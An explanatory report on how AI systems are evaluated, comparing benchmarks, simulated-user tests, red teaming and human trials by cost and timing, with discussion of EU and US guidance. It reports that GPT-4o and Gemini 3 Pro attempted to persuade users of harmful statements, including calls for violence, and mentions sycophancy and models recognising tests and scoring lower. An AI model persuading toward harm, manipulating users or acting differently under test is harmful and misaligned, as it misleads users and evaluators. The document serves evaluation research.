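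A simulator that suits one population may also be wrong for another. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt τ-bench tasks with a GPT-4o agent, and concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for human users. The researchers recruited mainly through Prolific, but in Nigeria they relied on participants' contacts, so differences between countries may partly reflect who took part.

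### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Simulated users don't need to be as realistic when a test measures what the model will do rather than how a person will respond. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) uses them in the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures how readily a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds.

The model under test is instructed to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. Another copy of GPT-4o classifies each reply as an attempt to persuade or not, and a smaller model identifies refusals. The 600 statements range from harmless preferences to calls for serious violence. A run takes about ten minutes through a company's servers, and no person has to read arguments for terrorism.

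GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 most harmful statements but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. A safety test that used only direct requests would have missed these persuasion attempts.

Kowal and colleagues checked the judge against the majority view of three researchers and found 84% agreement overall and 77% on the most harmful statements. The judge could tell whether a model had attempted to persuade, but it could not rate the strength of an attempt on a fine scale, so APE records only whether one occurred. Using four other models as judges gave similar results, with GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful statements ranging from 56% to 65%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the simulated user, GPT-4o refused 19% of the time instead of 28%, though chance could account for some of that difference.

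*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90% of the time with little reasoning and about 25% with more, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator who tested only one reasoning setting could have reached the wrong conclusion about whether Google's model had improved.

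Like APE, Google's own evaluation found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models. It is less certain whether the newer model changes more minds. Kowal and colleagues think it probably does, because the odds of a change more than doubled on one of Google's measures. But the margins of error were too wide for Google's data to settle the question, and APE has no data on real people's beliefs.

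### Where cheap tests have worked

In the *Science* study of persuasion, for example, a reward model predicted which replies would change people's minds, and its predictions held up in a randomised trial with different people.

The reward model had learned from people's actual reactions, whereas a medical exam contains no information about how patients use an answer. Developers of a health chatbot could try the same approach by recording which conversations led parents to measure the right dose, training a judge to predict this, and using the judge to compare later versions of the chatbot. They would need to check the judge regularly, because a new version might confuse parents in ways that did not appear in the earlier conversations.

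Cheap tests can also predict that a model will help people but not how much. In the computer-based biology trial, for example, novices did better with the models' help but usually scored lower than the models did alone.

### What a fair test of prediction needs

The medical trial is strong evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results for users. It is much weaker evidence about whether higher-scoring models give users better results than lower-scoring ones, which is what someone choosing between models needs to know. Command R+ scored lowest of the three models when working alone (90.8%), yet mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations (73.2%). But the margins of error on the conversation figures overlap, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

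With three models, the correlation between two tests has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten models the figure is 0.63, and with twenty it is 0.44. The models also need to differ in ability. If they all score between 90% and 100% on the cheap test, their scores can't explain large differences in how well their users do.

The tasks should match as well. A licensing question about gallstones and a decision about whether to call an ambulance require different knowledge, so a low correlation between them may have nothing to do with users. The simulated patients were a better comparison because they had the same scenarios and questions as the participants. Researchers can change one thing at a time by giving the model the full scenario, then a patient's incomplete message, then a live conversation.

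Both tests also have to be reliable, meaning that differences between scores mostly reflect real differences rather than chance. Unreliable scores weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × sqrt(reliability of cheap test × reliability of human result)

Suppose the true correlation between a cheap test and a trial with people is 0.8, the test has a reliability of 0.5 and the trial has a reliability of 0.8. The expected observed correlation is then 0.8 × sqrt(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.51. Researchers studying only ten models would probably fail to detect it, and might wrongly conclude that the cheap test predicts nothing. More exam questions and more participants per model would both help by making the measurements more reliable.

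A study of this size is feasible for medical advice. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 and collected 600 answers per model. At the same rate, paying participants to test 20 models would cost about £15,000, plus staff and computing. The researchers should publish their predictions before the human results arrive. They should then repeat the exercise with models released later, because the relationship may not hold for a model trained to do well on the cheap test.

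## Cost, speed and the order in which to use the methods

An evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a new model for a few dollars, but rerunning a trial means finding and paying new participants. Evaluators therefore tend to run the cheap tests on every model and save trials for the questions that cheap tests leave open.

### What the methods cost

Few evaluators publish their costs. In a survey of open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues found reported costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship to task difficulty. In the table below, "est." marks a rough estimate, and the last three columns describe the usual case for each type.

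| Type | Money | People's time | Time to a result | Realism | Shows effects on people | Ease of repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $60 for 2,000 answers (est.) | Hours of staff time (est.) | Minutes to a day (est.) | Low | No | High |
| Agent benchmark | $17,000 to $48,000 per run for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Days of staff time (est.) | Days (est.) | Medium | No | High |
| Open-world evaluation | $1,000 for the iPhone app, $20,000 for the C compiler | Eight hours to set up the app test, plus reading the logs | About ten days for the app | High | No | Low |
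| Test with simulated users | Under $1,000 (est.) | Hours of staff time (est.) | Ten minutes for the Attempt to Persuade Eval | Low to medium | No | High |
| Red teaming | $80,000 for five experts (est.) | 800 hours over four weeks (est.) | Weeks (est.) | Medium | No | Medium |
| Trusted-tester programme | Up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing | Testers' working time | About a month to Glasswing's first results | High | No | Low |
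| Persuasion trial | $77,000 for 3,200 people (est.) | 1,070 hours from participants (est.) | Three to six months (est.) | Medium | Yes | Medium |
| Uplift trial | $1.9 million for the laboratory biology trial | Four staff for over a year, 153 participants for eight weeks | Over a year | Medium | Yes | Low |
| Field experiment | $150 an hour for developers in METR's first trial | Participants' ordinary work | Four to five years for the Swedish mammography trial | High | Yes | Low |
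| Field observation | Tens of thousands of dollars (est.) | Weeks of staff time (est.) | Under two months for Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations | High | Seldom | High, if logs exist |

Costs vary widely within each type of evaluation. The British medical-advice trial paid its participants only about £2,900 in total, because they took part online in one sitting instead of spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

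### The first test and the next

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the cost of developing an evaluation from the cost of running it. The difference matters when models change every few months, as three examples with assumed prices show.

A benchmark of 500 medical questions costs $100,000 to write if experts spend two hours on each question at $100 an hour. Asking a model each question four times produces 2,000 answers. If each prompt is 500 tokens and each reply 1,500, the answers cost $48 at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A model judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 for each answer adds $15 at the same prices, which brings the cost of the run to $63. If the tested model wrote 20,000 tokens per answer, most of them reasoning, the run would cost about $620.

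A persuasion trial in which 3,200 participants each spend 20 minutes at $12 an hour costs $12,800 in participant pay, or $16,640 with a 30% recruitment fee. The AI's side of the conversations costs about $100. Two researchers, at $10,000 a month each, spend three months on design and ethical approval. Repeating the trial on another model takes one researcher two weeks and requires a new set of participants.

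In **an eight-week laboratory trial**, paying 150 people $20 an hour for 20 hours a week costs $480,000. Materials and laboratory space cost $3,000 per person, or $450,000. Four staff work for a year at $120,000 each. A repeat needs the same staff for only four months, but the other costs stay the same.

| | Benchmark | Persuasion trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $100,100 | $76,700 | $1,410,000 |
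| Each further model | $63 | $21,700 | $1,090,000 |
| Repeat as a share of the first | 0.06% | 28% | 77% |
| Total for three models | $100,200 | $120,200 | $3,590,000 |

At these prices, the benchmark costs more than the persuasion trial for the first model and becomes cheaper only at the third. For an evaluator who wants to test a single product once, a small trial may therefore cost no more than a good new benchmark. The laboratory trial stays expensive because most of its budget goes on people and materials that the next trial will need again.

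### When the model changes before the result arrives

The medical-advice trial tested models from 2024 and appeared in 2026, after newer models had replaced all of them. If a developer releases a model every four months and a trial takes a year from choosing a model to publishing, the result describes a model three generations old.

Researchers can't easily catch up by rerunning the trial. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that if reviewers asked for results on another model, the researchers would have to recruit new participants. Another pointed out that people become more familiar with AI within six months, so a second trial would differ from the first in its participants as well as its model.

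One response is to test several generations of models in the same trial and estimate how the effect changes with capability. Suppose models that score 40, 50 and 60 on a biology benchmark raise novices' success rate by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points. If the trend continued, a model that scores 70 would raise it by 8 points. That estimate could be much too low if the new model gets novices past a step where almost everyone had failed.

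Researchers can also reuse the tasks, instructions, grading rules and software from an earlier trial. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that a group of organisations could split the cost of building shared tasks. Reuse lets the next trial start sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time participants need to complete it.

A trial can also add new models while it is running. Medical researchers call this a platform trial, and the British RECOVERY trial used the design to add Covid-19 treatments as they became available. The models can share a control group, so testing three at once with 1,600 people per group takes 6,400 people instead of the 9,600 needed for three separate trials.

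The saving is smaller if the models join at different times, because each model should be compared with control participants from the same period. For example, 40% of the control group might calculate a child's dose correctly in spring and 50% in autumn, after search engines improve. If 60% of people using the spring model and 65% of those using the autumn model get it right, the uplift has fallen from 20 points to 15. Comparing the autumn model with the spring control group would wrongly suggest that the uplift had risen to 25 points.

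A company that releases a product in stages could run an experiment almost for free. One of the practitioners noted that companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once. If the company randomly chooses which clinics get a health chatbot in January and which in April, researchers can compare the two groups for three months. The comparison can't measure slower effects, such as loss of skill, because every clinic has the chatbot from April.

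If no new trial is possible, evaluators have to decide how far the old result still applies. If a model helped novices do something dangerous, a more capable successor probably will too, unless its safeguards are better. A finding of no uplift is much less likely to hold, because the successor may be able to do what the older model could not.

### Waiting for a trial or acting on early evidence

One reason to wait is that early evidence can be misleading. Novices made large gains with AI on written biology tasks, but the laboratory trial found no significant benefit. Restrictions also take a useful product away from people who would have used it safely, and after several false alarms people may ignore a real one.

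The case for acting early is strongest when the harm would be hard to reverse. Kapoor and colleagues argue that institutions need time to prepare for new AI abilities, and that early demonstrations can give them that time because adoption lags behind what the best systems can do. By the time a trial shows that ordinary people can use an ability, institutions may have little time left to prepare.

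Whether to switch a feature off during a trial depends on the probability of harm and the cost of each mistake. Suppose early tests suggest a 10% chance that a chatbot feature causes serious overdoses, with harm equivalent to $30 million a month if it does. Switching the feature off costs users $1 million a month in lost benefits. Leaving it on during a six-month trial has an expected cost of 0.1 × $30 million × 6 = $18 million, compared with $6 million for switching it off. At these costs, switching it off is better whenever the chance of harm is above 3.3%. If the harm were only $5 million a month, the threshold would be 20%, and it would be better to leave the feature on during the trial.

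Developers can often take early action that is easy to undo, such as limiting a feature to some users while a trial runs. They should state beforehand which result would lead them to lift the restriction, since otherwise it could stay in place after the evidence no longer supports it.

### Running the cheap tests first

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap methods that interfere little with the developer's work, such as multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails a simplified task, it is unlikely to manage the real one, and the evaluator can stop. If the model does well, or if the test is saturated or inconclusive, the evaluator moves on to more realistic tasks, with longer runs or more tools, until the risk estimate is reliable enough.

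Three tests measure whether a model could help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. Real attackers get no such hint, so success is only weak evidence of danger, but failure even with the hint is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but it requires setting up several systems. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and seems to be the most expensive. A regulator might ask for HonestCyberEval by default and for one of the others if there are signs of higher risk.

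The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise suggests using automated tests as a baseline or screening tool, alongside periodic human review. It leaves open whether running a cheaper version of an evaluation that uses less computing power is good practice.

Using the methods in sequence can also prevent wasted trials of products meant to help people. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, gives the example of a chatbot that coaches people on nutrition. Before testing whether it improves outcomes, its developers need to know that it is safe, that its advice is scientifically sound and that people use it regularly. If developers can already see from the usage logs that most people abandon the chatbot after a week, they would learn little more from a year-long trial.

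Drug testing is the best-known sequence of this kind. After laboratory and animal studies, researchers usually give a drug to a few dozen people in phase 1 to study its safety and dosage. In phase 2 they look for signs of benefit and side effects in up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3 they compare the drug with an alternative in hundreds or thousands. Monitoring continues after approval, because rare side effects may appear only when many people take the drug. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that AI products need rigorous evaluation, as medicines, food and bridges do.

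A health chatbot could go through similar stages, starting with benchmarks and red teaming. A small trial would then test whether parents measure the right dose, a field experiment would measure children's health, and logs and incident reports would reveal rarer problems after release. But a drug keeps the same chemical composition from phase 1 to phase 3, while a developer may update a chatbot several times between the first test and the last, and has to decide after each update which stages to repeat. Most chatbots also reach the public without anything like a phase 3 trial.

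### When the screening test misses real hazards

A sequence of tests can only find hazards that its first stage flags. Suppose a developer has a list of 100 possible hazards, of which 10 are real, and investigating each one in a trial costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $100 million, so the developer first uses a cheap screening test and runs trials only on the items it flags. The table compares two screening tests that each wrongly flag 18 of the 90 harmless items.

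| | Screen that catches 90% | Screen that catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards sent to a trial | 9 | 4 |
| False alarms sent to a trial | 18 | 18 |
| Cost of the trials | $27 million | $22 million |
| Real hazards cleared without a trial | 1 | 6 |

The worse screen saves $5 million, and the developer gets no sign that it has missed six hazards. Better trials can't make up for this, because

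share of hazards found = share the screen catches × share the trials detect

If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a hazard, the sequence with the worse screen finds 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the real hazards. Perfect trials would raise this to only 40%.

A screen can miss a hazard because it includes no test for that hazard, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy. It can also miss one because the harness is poor or the model recognizes the test, either of which can lower the score. Evaluators should rule out these explanations before they stop testing because a screen found no hazard.

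The developer can lower the threshold for a trial, which catches more hazards but also produces more false alarms. It can also run trials on a random sample of the items that passed. In the example, the worse screen clears 78 items, including six real hazards. A random sample of ten would have about a 57% chance of including at least one hazard. The ten trials would cost $10 million, but without some such check the developer can't learn how often its screen is wrong.

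### What the rules ask for

The European Union AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out such a sequence for the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at chosen points throughout a model's life, for example when training has used a certain amount of computation. These tests don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the safety chapter, but their results can trigger a fuller assessment. A full assessment is always required before release.

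For the full assessment, Appendix 3 asks for several things besides valid and reproducible results:

- elicitation at least as good as what likely misusers could manage, and tools that match the model's expected use
- tests of whether safeguards withstand deliberate attacks
- qualified evaluators with enough computing power, staff and access, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards
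- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most risks and methods
- independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions

The code lists human uplift studies as a possible method but doesn't require them. The suggested minimum of twenty business days is enough for many automated tests and some red teaming, but it is only half the length of the biology trial's laboratory work, without counting recruitment or analysis. A company that allows only the minimum will therefore have to rely on trials of earlier models.

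The code also lets companies reuse earlier work by skipping outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A model may qualify if it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, raises no materially different risk scenario, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Companies may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, which could become a loophole. If each of five new models scores 2 points higher than the last and serves as the reference for the next, the fifth will score 10 points above the last model that outsiders tested. The code asks for a safety margin to cover measurement error, but a fixed limit on the total increase since the last outside test would address the problem more directly.

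For their most capable models, companies must update their report to the AI Office at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model is due within a month. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (July 2025), following the code is optional, and the European Commission's enforcement was due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies that don't follow the code must still comply with the underlying law. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives more practical advice on making benchmarks and uplift studies of general-purpose AI valid and reproducible.

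US guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST says such tests can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft on uplift for comment until 22 February 2027. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models.

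Developers' reports are uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the reports of eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, with the code's requirements on elicitation. It found details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such details help readers judge whether a low score reflects the model's limited abilities or a weak attempt to bring them out.

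### Choosing tests on a limited budget

Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity, base their advice on the EU legal principle of proportionality. Under this principle, an evaluation should provide useful information about the risk, be the least burdensome of the equally informative options, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. To provide useful information, it has to be realistic, relevant to the specific risk, scientifically rigorous and able to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, which a saturated benchmark can't do, however cheap it is.

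Suppose a regulator can choose between three tests for the same hazard. Test A catches 60% of dangerous models and costs $1,000, test B catches 80% and costs $10,000, and test C catches 75% and costs $20,000. If all three raise equally few false alarms, the regulator can reject test C, because test B is both cheaper and better. Choosing between A and B requires a value judgement about whether catching another 20% of dangerous models is worth $9,000, which it almost certainly is for a serious hazard.

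Real tests are harder to compare because they provide different kinds of information. One may cover more types of attack while another gives a more precise result, and no agreed measure combines the two. Besides costing money, a test may require access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupt its use. The same test is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. Mougan and colleagues therefore want researchers who create an evaluation to document how informative and burdensome it is compared with the alternatives.

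An evaluator with little money can start by asking which results would change the decision. If a company would release its chatbot whether it scored 85% or 95% on a medical exam, another exam isn't worth paying for. But if it would delay the release after learning that one parent in ten measures the wrong dose, a trial with a few hundred parents is probably a better use of its budget.
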